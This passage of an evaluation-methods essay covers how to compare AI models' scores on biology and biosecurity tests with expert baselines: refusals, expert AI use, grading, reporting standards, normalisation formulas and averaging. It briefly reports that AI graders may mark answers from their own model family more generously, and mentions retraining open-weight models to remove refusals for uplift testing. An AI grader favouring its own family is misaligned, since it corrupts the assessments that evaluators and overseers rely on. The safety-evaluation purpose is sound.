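On World Class Biology, Reflection reports that Beam scores 37.9% with refusals counted as wrong and 39.8% with them excluded. Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and dividing 37.9% by 95.1% gives the second figure, apart from rounding. Excluding refusals moves Beam from eighth to sixth among 13 models but barely affects the comparison with experts, raising its score from 2.7 to 2.8 times their mean of about 14%.

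The 39.8% figure is accurate only if Beam would have done as well on the refused questions as on the rest. Otherwise, its score could be anywhere from 37.9%, if it would have got all the refused questions wrong, to 42.8%, if it would have got them all right.

The range is much wider for a model that refuses often, such as Claude Opus 4, which refused in about half of its attempts at fragment design on ABC-Bench.

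| | Beam, World Class Biology | Claude Opus 4, fragment design |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 4.9% | 52% |
| Score without refusals | 39.8% | 71% |
| Score if every refusal counts as zero | 37.9% | about 34% |
| Score if every refused attempt would have been perfect | 42.8% | about 86% |
| Expert mean | 14% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4 is either level with the experts or more than twice as good, depending on how refusals are treated. Liu and colleagues mark a score as low-confidence if the model refused at least half the time, and leave it blank if the model refused everything or nearly everything. Four of the eight models have no score on the screening task for this reason, so the finding that every model beat the median expert covers only the models that mostly answered. A blank is more accurate than a zero, which would make it look as if some newer Claude models had lost an ability that Claude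 Sonnet 4 had.

Refusals should count as failures if the aim is to estimate how much help an ordinary user would get. If the aim is to estimate what someone could do after getting round the safeguards, it's better to exclude refusals or test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The second estimate is especially relevant for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests before testing it, and checked that it never refused a ProtocolQA question.

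Retraining can also change a model's abilities. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite an OpenAI model that scored higher on two such tests with its safeguards than without them.

If an evaluator does exclude the questions a model refused, they should exclude the same questions from the experts' scores. A comparison of several models should use only the questions that all of them answered, if enough remain.

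Readers can't always tell whether a model refused a question or got it wrong. Reflection doesn't separate the two on HPCT or its other select-all tests, so Beam's results there may be slightly too low. Reflection also counts only an explicit unwillingness to answer as a refusal, while Liu and colleagues include partial answers in which the model cited safety concerns.

### Experts who secretly use AI

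An expert who asks a chatbot for help no longer provides a human baseline. If the chatbot is better than the expert, this raises the baseline and makes the tested model look worse. Suppose eight experts score 20% without help, and two others submit AI answers that score 60%. The mean rises from 20% to 28%, so a model that scores 60% falls from 3 times the expert mean to about 2.1 times. The median stays at 20%, which is one reason to report it.

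Liu and colleagues told participants not to use AI and asked them to declare whether they had. They compared the submissions by hand with answers from AI models, and took screenshots of people's work through Upwork, the freelancing site where they hired some participants. These checks would catch careless cheating, but the screenshots wouldn't show AI use on a second computer or a phone.

Comparing experts' answers with a model's to detect AI use works better for long pieces of code than for select-all questions, where a correct answer looks the same whoever gives it. For select-all questions, it is stronger evidence of AI use if an expert repeatedly makes the same unusual mistakes as a particular model. Experts can also use AI unintentionally, since search engines now often show AI-written summaries above their results. An evaluator who allows web searches should say whether reading those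 summaries counts as using AI.

### When graders disagree

Software can mark a select-all test by comparing the answer with the key, but formatting errors can make it misread answers. Reflection found that some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, which made the software treat clear answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before marking.

Marking written answers takes judgement, and evaluators increasingly use AI models to do it. Reflection had a jury of three models mark the answers for World Class Biology and accepted the majority verdict. The 14% expert figure came from SecureBio's own study, so the same jury may not have marked the experts' answers. All three jurors were also among the 13 models being compared. This is a concern because researchers have found that AI graders can recognise answers from their own model family and mark them more generously, as McCaslin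 and colleagues note.

A grader that treats experts and models alike can still distort the ratio of the model's score to the experts'. Suppose experts get 14% of answers right, a model gets 38% right, and the grader misjudges 5% of all answers, whether right or wrong. Because most answers are wrong, the grader accepts more wrong answers than it rejects right ones. The experts' score rises to about 17.6% and the model's to 39.2%, so the ratio falls from 2.7 to 2.2.

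Raw agreement between graders can be misleading for the same reason. If two graders each reject 86% of answers, they'll agree about 76% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If these graders agree on 90% of answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.76)/(1 − 0.76), or about 0.58.

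OpenAI says it checked its automated grader for long written answers against a biosecurity expert and adjusted the marking guide in response, but it doesn't report how closely the two agreed. A stronger check would mix the experts' and models' answers, hide who wrote them, and have both the grader and several specialists mark a sample. This would show whether the grader treats the two groups differently.

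### What model reports disclose

Most of these checks depend on details that only the evaluator has. McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a list of 28 reporting criteria, with advice from 23 experts in government, industry and research. Each criterion has a minimum standard and a higher standard for full credit.

A report with a human baseline must at least give the number of participants, their qualifications, summary statistics for their scores, the time allowed and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also give the recruitment method, a measure of uncertainty, the reason for choosing the statistic, the incentives and the time participants typically spent on a question. A company that has no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. These details must appear in the model report itself, even if another organisation tested the experts.

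STREAM requires a report to disclose important differences between the experts' test and the model's for full credit, but not for minimum credit. Anyone calculating a ratio should treat this disclosure as a minimum requirement. STREAM also assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a company could get full marks for thoroughly describing a poor baseline.

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues compared three reports from that spring with the standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. The share was lower for individual tests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, and the Gemini report no more than 5 of 19 on any test.

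The reports had different gaps. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its VCT results but no human scores. OpenAI and Anthropic included human scores but left out the intervals. OpenAI clearly explained its change to ProtocolQA's format, but not the implications of using a single-answer version of VCT. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended format for VCT. The reports are now well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

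To show what the Gemini report was missing, they added expert scores from other publications to its chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. But for VCT, they had to compare the model's score on the single-answer version with the experts' score on the harder select-all version. They acknowledge this in the caption, but the bars alone make the model look better against virologists than it would have on a matched test.

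## Choosing the conversion formula

After the experts and the model have taken the same test, an evaluator has to turn their two scores into one comparison. Beam scored 61% on HPCT, where the expert baseline is 31%. Its lead can be expressed as 30 percentage points, as 1.97 times the expert score, or as 43% of the distance between the expert score and a perfect one. All three are correct, but which test a model did best on can depend on the formula used.

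There are five main formulas. In what follows, scores are fractions between 0 and 1 unless they have a percent sign, and the ceiling *c* is 1 unless stated otherwise. (Mistakes in an answer key can lower it.)

### Five formulas

The *plain difference* is *s* − *e*, the model's score minus the expert baseline. Each extra right answer counts the same, so going from 10% to 20% adds as much as going from 80% to 90%. The difference ranges from −*e* to 1 − *e*, so a perfect model leads by 10 points if experts score 90% and by 86 points if they score 14%. The plain difference is the right choice for estimating how many more questions out of 100 the model would answer correctly than the experts.

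The *ratio to expert*, *s*/*e*, suits questions about how many times as often the model succeeds as the expert does. A rise from 5% to 10% counts the same as one from 40% to 80%, because both double the score. The relative difference, (*s* − *e*)/*e*, is the ratio minus one, so a ratio of 1.5 means the model gave 50% more correct answers than the expert.

Because *s* can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1/*e*. On ABC-Bench, for example, Liu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on fragment design, where experts averaged 0.33, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores on the robot task, where experts averaged 0.20. The ratios are 3.0 and 5.0, but they differ only because the experts' scores do, so the gap doesn't show that AI is much better at programming robots than at designing fragments.

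The ratio also becomes unstable when experts score close to zero. If they score 2%, an error of one percentage point in the baseline can double the ratio, and if they score zero, the ratio is undefined. This would be a problem on fragment design if an evaluator used the median expert as the baseline, because that expert scored roughly zero.

The *share of headroom* is (*s* − *e*)/(*c* − *e*). The experts fell short of the ceiling by *c* − *e*, and the model covered *s* − *e* of that distance. With a ceiling of 1, the formula can be rewritten as 1 − (1 − *s*)/(1 − *e*), which is the proportion by which the model reduces the experts' error rate. If experts score 90% and a model scores 95%, the ratio of right answers is only 1.06, but the model makes half as many mistakes, so its share of headroom is 0.5. (This is a net figure. The model may get some questions wrong that the experts got right.)

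A perfect model has a share of headroom of 1, and a model that gets everything wrong has a share of −*e*/(*c* − *e*). As expert scores approach the ceiling, the denominator shrinks towards zero, so small differences in score produce large differences in the share. With a ceiling of 100%, a model that is 5 points behind the experts has a share of −0.1 if they score 50%, −0.5 if they score 90% and −5 if they score 99%. If experts score at the ceiling, the share is undefined.

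With the share of headroom, equal leads and deficits also produce scores of different sizes. A model that scores 90% against experts' 80% gets +0.5, while one that scores 80% against experts' 90% gets −1. This formula is best for measuring how much of the possible improvement over experts a model has achieved.

The *log-odds gap* is ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)] − ln[*e*/(1 − *e*)]. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so a score of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Each doubling of the odds adds about 0.69 to their logarithm. A one-unit increase in the gap takes a score from 50% to 73%, from 90% to 96%, or from 99% to 99.6%. The gap has no upper or lower limit.

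The argument for using log-odds comes from the Rasch model, a standard model in educational testing. In this model, the log-odds of a right answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. If all the questions are equally difficult, subtracting the experts' log-odds from the AI model's cancels the difficulty and leaves only the difference in ability. The log-odds gap is therefore attractive for comparing an AI model's lead over experts on easy and hard tests.

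Real tests contain questions of varying difficulty, which shrinks the log-odds gap between a model and experts. Suppose experts get 88% of a test's easy questions right and 12% of its hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A model that is one log-odds unit ahead on every question gets 95% and 27%. Overall, the experts score 50% and the model scores 61%, which is a gap of 0.45 instead of 1. The same difference in ability can therefore produce a smaller gap on a test whose questions vary more in difficulty.

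Log-odds are also infinite for scores of 0% or 100%. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the results. With ten perfect runs on the robot task, the odds become 10.5 to 0.5 and the gap over the experts is about 4.4. With 100 perfect runs, the gap would be about 6.7. This increase would come from running the test more times, so it's clearer to report the perfect score and leave the gap out.

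The *expert percentile* is the share of tested experts whose score the model exceeds. It runs from 0% to 100%, and each expert the model passes adds the same amount (about 8 percentage points with 12 experts), however far apart the experts' scores are. The formula still works when scores are near the floor or ceiling, but the percentile stops rising once the model has beaten everyone. It also needs a rule for ties. Claude Opus 4.6 tied with one expert on fragment design, which puts it at the 92nd percentile if ties don't count and the 96th if they count as half a win. The percentile suits questions about how many specialists a model outperforms.

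The table shows how a lead of 10 points looks under the first four formulas when the experts' score changes.

| Experts | Model | Difference | Ratio | Share of headroom | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.00 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 85% | 95% | 10 points | 1.12 | 0.67 | 1.21 |

The ratio makes the lead look largest on the hard test, and the share of headroom makes it look largest on the easy one. The log-odds gap gives more weight to leads near either end of the score scale than to those in the middle, because it combines the other two measures. When the ceiling is 1, it equals ln(ratio) − ln(1 − share of headroom).

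### Where the formulas agree

The difference, ratio, share of headroom and log-odds gap always give the same answer on whether a model is above the expert baseline. If *s* is greater than *e*, then *s* − *e* is positive and *s*/*e* is greater than 1. The share of headroom, (*s* − *e*)/(*c* − *e*), is also positive as long as experts score below the ceiling, *c*. The log-odds gap is positive because a higher score always means higher odds. When *s* is below *e*, all these inequalities reverse. So if two evaluators use the same scores but disagree about whether a model beats the baseline, one of them has made a mistake.

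These four formulas also rank models the same way on any single test, because each one rises with the model's score when the expert baseline is fixed. On World Class Biology, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 47.9% and Beam scored 37.9%, so Kimi K3 ranks higher under all four. The formula does affect how large that lead looks and how it compares with leads on other tests.

The expert percentile can differ from the other formulas on whether a model outperforms the experts. On fragment design, a model could score well below the expert mean and still beat more than half of the experts. Using the median as the baseline mostly removes this conflict, because a model that scores above the median has beaten at least half of the experts.

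When the baseline is the mean of the experts' individual scores, the ratio of the model's score to the baseline still sets a lower limit on the model's percentile among the experts. If a model scores twice the expert mean, at most half of the experts can have matched or beaten it. If more than half had, their scores alone would have pushed the mean above its actual value, since nobody can score below zero. In general, a model that scores *s* against an expert mean of *e* must have beaten at least 1 − *e*/*s* of the experts.

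This guarantees that Beam outscored at least 63% of the experts on World Class Biology, where the expert mean was below 14%. Reflection doesn't give a percentile, so this lower bound is useful.

### Beam's results under four formulas

Reflection compares Beam with experts on four knowledge tests and reports only the plain differences between their scores. The table adds results from the other formulas except the percentile, which requires the experts' individual scores. Some expert figures are means and others are medians, a problem that affects every column.

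| Test | Beam | Experts | Difference | Ratio | Share of headroom | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 48.5% | 33% | 15.5 points | 1.47 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| World Class Biology | 37.9% | 14% | 23.9 points | **2.71** | 0.28 | 1.32 |
| VCT, text only | 52% | 21.1% | **30.9 points** | 2.46 | 0.39 | **1.40** |
| HPCT | 61% | 31% | 30.0 points | 1.97 | **0.43** | 1.25 |

Beam's biggest lead, in bold, is on VCT when measured by the difference or the log-odds gap, on World Class Biology when measured by the ratio, and on HPCT when measured by the share of headroom. With the same scores, a company that wanted to stress its model's general scientific knowledge could choose the ratio, and a critic worried about dangerous viruses could choose the share of headroom.

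World Class Biology ranks first on the ratio because its expert score is so low, even though Beam's raw score there is the lowest of the four. HPCT ranks first on the share of headroom because Beam scores highest there and so makes the fewest mistakes relative to the experts'. VCT ranks second on both measures, and it ranks first on the log-odds gap because that measure combines the other two.

MBCT comes last in every column. Any reasonable formula would give it a smaller lead than VCT or HPCT, because Beam scored lower on MBCT than on either of them and the experts scored higher. Evaluators can check for this before calculating anything. If the model scored higher on test A than on test B, and the experts scored lower on A, any reasonable formula will show a larger lead on A.

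World Class Biology, VCT and HPCT are harder to compare. Across the three, in that order, the experts' scores rise from 14% to 21.1% to 31%, and Beam's rise from 37.9% to 52% to 61%. Whether Beam's lead grows or shrinks depends on how much more a percentage point should count when the experts' score is higher, which can't be determined from the scores.

The rankings don't always differ this much between formulas. For Kimi K3, World Class Biology comes first and VCT second on the difference, ratio and log-odds gap. On the share of headroom, HPCT comes first and VCT last, so a statement such as "the model's lead is smallest in virology" would be true under that formula and false under the other three.

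### Correcting for guessing

Suppose someone taking a multiple-choice test knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, with a chance *g* of being right each time. Their expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. Rearranging gives the chance-corrected score, *k* = (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*), which is the fraction of the distance from chance level to a perfect score that the test-taker has covered. This is the same formula as the share of headroom, with chance level in place of the expert baseline. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between graders, also has this form.

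An evaluator who corrects for guessing has to correct both the model's score and the experts' score. For example, WMDP-Bio questions have four options, so *g* is 0.25. Meta's model scored 90.3%, and the expert figure is about 60%. Correction lowers these to 87.1% and 46.7%.

| Scores used | Difference | Ratio | Share of headroom | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither corrected | 30.3 points | 1.51 | 0.76 | 1.83 |
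| Both corrected | 40.4 points | 1.87 | 0.76 | 2.04 |
| Only the model's corrected | 27.1 points | 1.45 | 0.68 | 1.50 |
| Only the experts' corrected | 43.6 points | 1.94 | 0.82 | 2.36 |

Correcting both scores for guessing raises the difference, the ratio and the log-odds gap, because guessing had helped the experts more than the model. The share of headroom stays the same, since the correction divides both the model's lead and the experts' distance from the ceiling by 1 − *g*. If everyone faced the same chance level, the percentile also stays the same, because the correction doesn't change the test-takers' order.

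Correcting only the model's score or only the experts' score for guessing can reverse which one is higher. Suppose a model scores 55% on a four-option test and experts score 50%. Correcting only the model's score lowers it to 40%, so the model looks worse than the experts. This could easily happen if an evaluator took the two scores from different papers and only one paper had corrected for guessing.

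Correcting for chance can also make the ratio unstable. If experts score 27% on a four-option test and a model scores 50%, the raw ratio is 1.9, but the corrected ratio is 12.5 because the experts' score is only 2 points above chance. These scores show that the experts did little better than guessing, and the exact ratio adds nothing useful.

Select-all tests with exact-match scoring need much less correction for chance. Even if every MBCT question had only four statements, the chance level would be 6.25%, and correcting both scores for it would raise Beam's ratio from 1.47 to 1.58. The actual effect must be smaller because many questions have more than four statements.

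The formula assumes that people who don't know an answer guess blindly, which is often untrue. An expert who knows 40% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on every other question will score 70% on average, and the correction will reduce that only to 60%.

Misconceptions have the opposite effect. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, analysed results from five-option physics tests, on which guessing would earn 20%. He warned that students with mistaken ideas about motion may score below that, because the test-writers based the wrong options on mistakes that students had made in interviews. A student who scored 15% would have a corrected score of about −6%. The same could happen on a biology test with tempting wrong answers. Evaluators shouldn't round an expert's negative corrected score up to zero, because this would raise the expert average.

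### Normalised gain in physics education

Physics education researchers have used the share of headroom for decades, under the name *normalised gain*. They test students before and after a course, then divide the average improvement by the largest improvement the class could have made. If a class goes from 40% to 70%, it has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, so its normalised gain is 0.5. The first test score corresponds to the expert baseline, and the second to the model's score.

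Hake made normalised gain popular with a survey of 62 introductory courses and 6,542 students. He wanted to compare teaching methods at schools and universities whose students started with very different knowledge. Raw improvement was a poor guide because classes that started higher tended to improve by fewer points (correlation −0.49). Normalised gain had almost no correlation with starting score (0.02).

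This suggested that normalised gain could be used to compare different classes fairly. It also clearly separated the teaching methods, averaging 0.23 in the 14 traditional courses and 0.48 in the 48 courses that had students discuss and work through problems in class. If the share of headroom worked as well for AI tests, evaluators could use it to compare a model's leads on tests of any difficulty.

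However, later data from 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses led Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) to conclude, in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains on concept inventories*, that normalised gain favours groups that start with high scores. Normalised gain had a correlation of 0.43 with the class's starting score. Cohen's *d*, which divides the improvement by the standard deviation of the students' scores, had a correlation of −0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

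To see whether this could change a study's conclusions, Nissen and colleagues compared men and women in 43 of the courses. Men had the higher average starting score in 41 of them. The effect was larger for men in 33 courses when measured by normalised gain, but in only 22 when measured by Cohen's *d*. A researcher could therefore find widespread inequality or almost none, depending on the formula.

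Defenders of normalised gain replied that a correlation between starting scores and gains doesn't prove bias. In *Why normalized gain should continue to be used*, Coletta and Steinert (2020) argued that Nissen's team had left out students' general ability. Students with stronger reasoning skills may both start higher and learn more from the same course, in which case the formula correctly measures a real difference. Coletta and Steinert gave five examples in which careful analysis showed no bias, and recommended considering reasoning-test or college-entrance scores alongside normalised gain. *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used to analyze concept inventories* (2024) attributes the correlation to measurement error, which can create one even when starting scores and gains are unrelated.

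Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024), in *Beyond normalized gain*, tested normalised gain and Cohen's *d* on 4,409 students who took the same physics course at one university over nine years. Students in spring classes were better prepared than students in autumn classes, although the teaching was the same. Both measures still showed a seasonal pattern, so neither had properly corrected for preparation. This supports the view that preparation affects learning, but it also means that switching from one formula to the other doesn't solve the problem.

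Christman and colleagues also identified the assumption behind normalised gain. The gain is the same at every starting score only if a graph of final scores against starting scores is a straight line that ends at 100% on both tests. At this university, the graph was a curve. For a class that started at 32%, the straight line predicted a final score of 54%, while the curve predicted 67%. The researchers knew of no study that had checked the assumption before reporting normalised gain.

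Evidence is mixed on whether normalised gain correlates with starting scores. McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016), in *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, cite one study that found a positive correlation and a later review of published results that found none. Coletta (2023), in *Evidence for a normal distribution of normalized gains*, disputes the claim that gains vary so wildly between courses that their average is meaningless.

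The comparison with AI testing isn't exact, because a class takes the first test and then learns, while experts and models are different test-takers. But the straight-line assumption carries over. The formula treats a model's score of 53% on a test where experts score 21% as equivalent to a score of 94% on a test where experts score 90%, because both give a share of headroom of about 0.4. Nobody has shown that these are equal achievements. Beam's shares on its four tests range from 0.23 to 0.43, so its scores don't follow a single line either.

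Another formula, similar to Cohen's *d*, divides the model's lead over the expert mean by the standard deviation of the experts' scores. On ABC-Bench, models with perfect scores were about 1.6 standard deviations above the expert mean on fragment design and about 3 above it on the robot task. This formula accounts for how much experts differ, but the result depends heavily on who was recruited. Scores from a group that mixes beginners with specialists will vary widely, which makes any model's lead look smaller.

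### Averaging before or after converting

Physics researchers have also calculated normalised gain in two ways. Hake averaged the scores and then applied the formula. Many others calculated a gain for each student and averaged the gains. McKagan and colleagues note that the results can differ by up to 10%, and that most studies don't say which method they used.

An evaluator with individual expert scores faces the same choice. Suppose a model scores 50% and five virologists score 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

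| Method | Ratio | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Average the experts' scores, then convert | 2.17 | 0.35 |
| Convert against each expert, then average | 2.75 | 0.34 |

The second method inflates the ratio because the weakest virologist contributes a value of 5. With the share of headroom, the strongest experts can distort the result. If one of the five had scored 98%, the model's share against that person alone would have been −24. Nissen and colleagues describe the same problem with individual students, whose gains could not exceed 1 but could fall to about −32.

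Averaging the experts' scores first avoids most of this instability. The plain difference doesn't have the problem at all, since both methods give 27 points.

### The share of headroom in IDA-Bench

*IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with a human baseline. Its 25 data analysis tasks are built from notebooks published on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. In each task, a model analyses a dataset while following step-by-step instructions from a simulated user, then submits predictions. The human baseline is the accuracy or error of the original notebook's predictions.

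The main results count how often a model matched or beat the human result in the notebook. To measure the size of the difference, Li and colleagues added a score that is 0 if the model equals the human result, 0.5 if it closes half the gap between the human result and perfection, and 1 if it is perfect. For tasks that measure accuracy, this is the share of headroom. For tasks that measure error, the formula is (human error − model error)/(human error − lowest possible error). If the lowest possible error is zero, a model with half the human error scores 0.5 and a model with three times the human error scores −2.

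(The published formula for accuracy has a misprint. It puts the theoretical lower bound in the denominator, where the explanation requires the upper bound. With a lower bound of zero, the printed version would give better models lower scores.)

All six models, which are now old, had negative averages, from −0.025 for OpenAI's o4-mini to −1.315 for DeepSeek-R1. The formula caps a model's score on each task at 1 but allows scores far below −1. If a human notebook reached 99% accuracy and a model reached 80%, the model would score −19 on that task. DeepSeek-R1 made valid submissions on 17 tasks, so a single result like that would lower its average by about 1.1.

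The averages also leave out runs that didn't produce a valid submission. OpenAI's o3 has a higher average than DeepSeek-V3 (−0.082 compared with −0.296), but it made valid submissions on only 12% of the tasks, compared with 96% for DeepSeek-V3, and matched the human baseline on 4%, compared with 24%. The share of tasks on which a model matched the human baseline is therefore a better guide to these two models than the average score.

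### Which formula to use

The best formula depends on what the evaluator wants to tell people. This table gives a starting point.

| Purpose | Formula | When to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how many more tasks out of 100 the model would get right | Plain difference | The tests being compared have very different expert scores |
| Describing how many times as often the model succeeds on a hard test | Ratio to expert | Experts score close to zero, or above about 50% |
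| Describing how far the model reduces the experts' error rate | Share of headroom | Experts score close to the ceiling |
| Comparing leads on tests of different difficulty | Log-odds gap | Either score is close to 0% or 100% |
| Setting a threshold in terms of human specialists | Expert percentile | There are few experts, or the model has beaten them all |

For a single test, the simple difference is usually enough, as long as the report gives both scores. Readers understand it immediately and can calculate the other measures themselves. The ratio is more striking, but anyone who uses it should also state the highest ratio possible on that test. For Beam's result on World Class Biology, "2.7 times the expert score, out of a possible 7.1" is much more informative than "2.7 times" alone.

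The log-odds gap is the best default for comparing several tests when the scores are mostly between about 5% and 95%. It avoids the ratio's bias towards tests on which experts do badly and the share of headroom's bias towards tests on which they do well. Its main drawback is that few readers find it intuitive, but an evaluator can translate it into odds. For example, Beam's gap of 1.40 on VCT means that its odds of answering correctly were about four times the experts'. This translation doesn't work on tests with partial credit, because a mean mark of 0.6 isn't the same as a 60% chance of success.

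A company that uses expert scores to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards should choose the formula before testing the model. Otherwise it could pick whichever formula keeps the model below the threshold. It should also check that the threshold can be reached. If experts score 55%, a rule such as "twice the expert score" sets the threshold at 110%, so the safeguards would never come into force.

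When a conclusion depends on comparing tests, evaluators should check it under more than one formula. Beam's lead over experts is smallest on MBCT under all four formulas, but whether it is largest on VCT depends on the formula. A report that calls the VCT lead the largest should name the formula in the same sentence.

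## Combining several tests into one figure

The obvious way to combine results from several biology tests into one figure is to average the expert-normalised scores. Each test's weight then depends on its expert baseline, so the average is less neutral than it looks.

### Hidden weights

The ratio to expert is the raw score multiplied by 1/*e*, so averaging ratios amounts to weighting each test's raw score by 1/*e*. With the share of headroom, the weight is 1/(1 − *e*), if the ceiling is 100%. (That formula also subtracts a constant, but the constant is the same for every model and doesn't affect which one comes out ahead.)

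The expert baseline is 14% on World Class Biology and 33% on MBCT. If each score is divided by its baseline, an extra percentage point adds 1/14 on World Class Biology and 1/33 on MBCT, so a World Class Biology point counts 2.4 times as much in the combined figure. If scores are measured as shares of the headroom between the baseline and 100%, the same points add 1/86 and 1/67, so a World Class Biology point counts 0.8 times as much.

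The table shows how much each of the four knowledge tests in Reflection's report on Beam would count in an average, depending on the formula.

| Test | Expert baseline | Weight with plain differences | Weight with ratios | Weight with shares of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 33% | 25% | 17% | 28% |
| World Class Biology | 14% | 25% | 39% | 22% |
| VCT, text only | 21.1% | 25% | 26% | 24% |
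| HPCT | 31% | 25% | 18% | 27% |

These weights affect comparisons between models such as Kimi K3 and Beam. Kimi K3 leads by 10.8 points on MBCT and by about 10 on World Class Biology. As ratios to the expert score, these leads are 0.33 and 0.71 respectively. As shares of the headroom above the expert score, they are 0.16 and 0.12.

World Class Biology makes up almost two-fifths of the total because experts did badly on it, not because anyone chose that weight. Experts may do badly because the questions are hard, the answer key is wrong, or the evaluator recruited the wrong people. Averaging ratios therefore gives the most weight to the tests whose baselines most need checking.

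An evaluator can at least publish the weights so that readers can see them and disagree. *CoEvoBench* (2026) uses five tests to measure how well AI models can improve a smaller AI system. Each test's weight is inversely proportional to the gap between two reference scores, one for the starting system and one for a stronger version. The published weights range from 7.39% for Telecom to 29.11% for BFCL-V4, which tests the use of software tools. A point on BFCL-V4 therefore counts almost four times as much as a point on Telecom. This difference reflects the size of the gaps rather than the importance of the skills.

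### How the formula can reverse a ranking

Suppose experts score 20% on a hard test and 80% on an easy one. Model A scores 40% and 80%, and model B scores 30% and 95%.

| | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio on the hard test | 2.00 | 1.50 | A |
| Ratio on the easy test | 1.00 | 1.19 | B |
| **Mean ratio** | **1.50** | **1.34** | **A** |
| Share of headroom on the hard test | 0.25 | 0.13 | A |
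| Share of headroom on the easy test | 0 | 0.75 | B |
| **Mean share of headroom** | **0.13** | **0.44** | **B** |

A is better on the hard test and B on the easy one under both formulas, but the formulas differ in which lead counts for more. Ratios give a point on the hard test four times the weight of a point on the easy test, and shares of headroom do the reverse.

A different group of experts can also reverse the ranking, even if the models' answers stay the same. A leads B by 10 points on the hard test and trails by 15 on the easy one, so A has the higher mean ratio only if the experts' score on the easy test is more than 1.5 times their score on the hard test. If new experts scored 50% on the hard test and 70% on the easy one, B would lead with a mean ratio of 0.98 to A's 0.97.

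### The geometric mean

Computer engineers had the same problem when they compared machines by dividing each one's results by those of a reference machine. When they took the ordinary average of these ratios, the choice of reference machine could affect which machine looked better. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean instead, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* ratios.

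For model A, the geometric mean is √(2.00 × 1.00) = 1.41. For model B, it is √(1.50 × 1.19) = 1.33. Writing out A's ratios shows why this helps:

√[(0.40/0.20) × (0.80/0.80)] = √(0.40 × 0.80) / √(0.20 × 0.80)

The denominator contains only the experts' scores, so it is the same for every model. If the experts scored 50% and 70% instead, the geometric means would fall to 0.96 and 0.90, but A would still be 6% ahead of B. On Reflection's four tests, the geometric mean of the ratios is 2.10 for Beam and 2.31 for Kimi K3, a lead of about 10% for Kimi K3 that would be the same with any group of experts.

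The baselines cancel only in comparisons between models, so the claim that Beam scores 2.10 times as high as experts still depends on every baseline.

The geometric mean also keeps the ratio's bias towards hard tests, because it treats every doubling as equal. If a model fell from 80 right answers to 40 on one 100-question test and rose from 2 to 4 on another, its geometric mean would stay the same. A single score of zero makes the mean zero. The method doesn't work for shares of headroom, since these can be negative.

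Critics in computing also objected that the geometric mean isn't proportional to the time a machine takes to run the programs. Similarly, a laboratory can't work out from a geometric mean of ratios how many tasks a model would get right.

Averaging plain differences or log-odds gaps also keeps the experts' scores from affecting the ranking, because they subtract the same amount from every model. In the invented example, though, both averages put B ahead, by 12.5 points to 10 for the mean difference and 1.05 to 0.49 for the mean log-odds gap. So methods that remove the experts' influence on the ranking can still disagree about which model is better. If an evaluator needs one average, the mean log-odds gap is a sensible default, for the same reasons as on single tests, as long as no score is close to 0% or 100%.

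### Human-normalised scores in Atari games

Researchers who train AI systems on Atari video games have argued for years about how to average scores across games. They usually test a system on 57 games with very different scoring scales. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, while those in Chopper Command can reach 999,900, so an average of raw scores mostly measures skill at Chopper Command. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, traces the practice of normalising each game's scores to Bellemare and colleagues, who introduced the set of games as a test in 2013. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues used normalised scores to show that their system, DQN, played many of the games at a human level.

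The human-normalised score is (system − random)/(human − random), which puts random play at 0 and the average human score at 1. If random play earns −20 points in Pong, a person earns 10 and a system earns 16, the system's normalised score is 36/30, or 1.2. On a biology test, chance level replaces random play and the expert baseline replaces the average human score, so the result is the ratio of the system's score to the expert's after both are corrected for guessing.

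Putting the games on one scale left open how to average them. A few games in which a system far outscores people can dominate the mean. Fan's example is Go-Explore, which had a better mean than several leading systems despite failing at many other games. The median avoids this, but it ignores how well a system does on its best and worst games, and developers can raise it by tuning their system for games near the middle. Fan recommends reporting both the mean and the median.

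Some researchers instead capped each game's score at 1, so that a very high score in one game couldn't offset a failure in another. Agent57 beat the average human score in all 57 games and so got a perfect capped score. But the capped score doesn't show how far a system exceeded the human score, and MuZero had a higher uncapped mean and median than Agent57.

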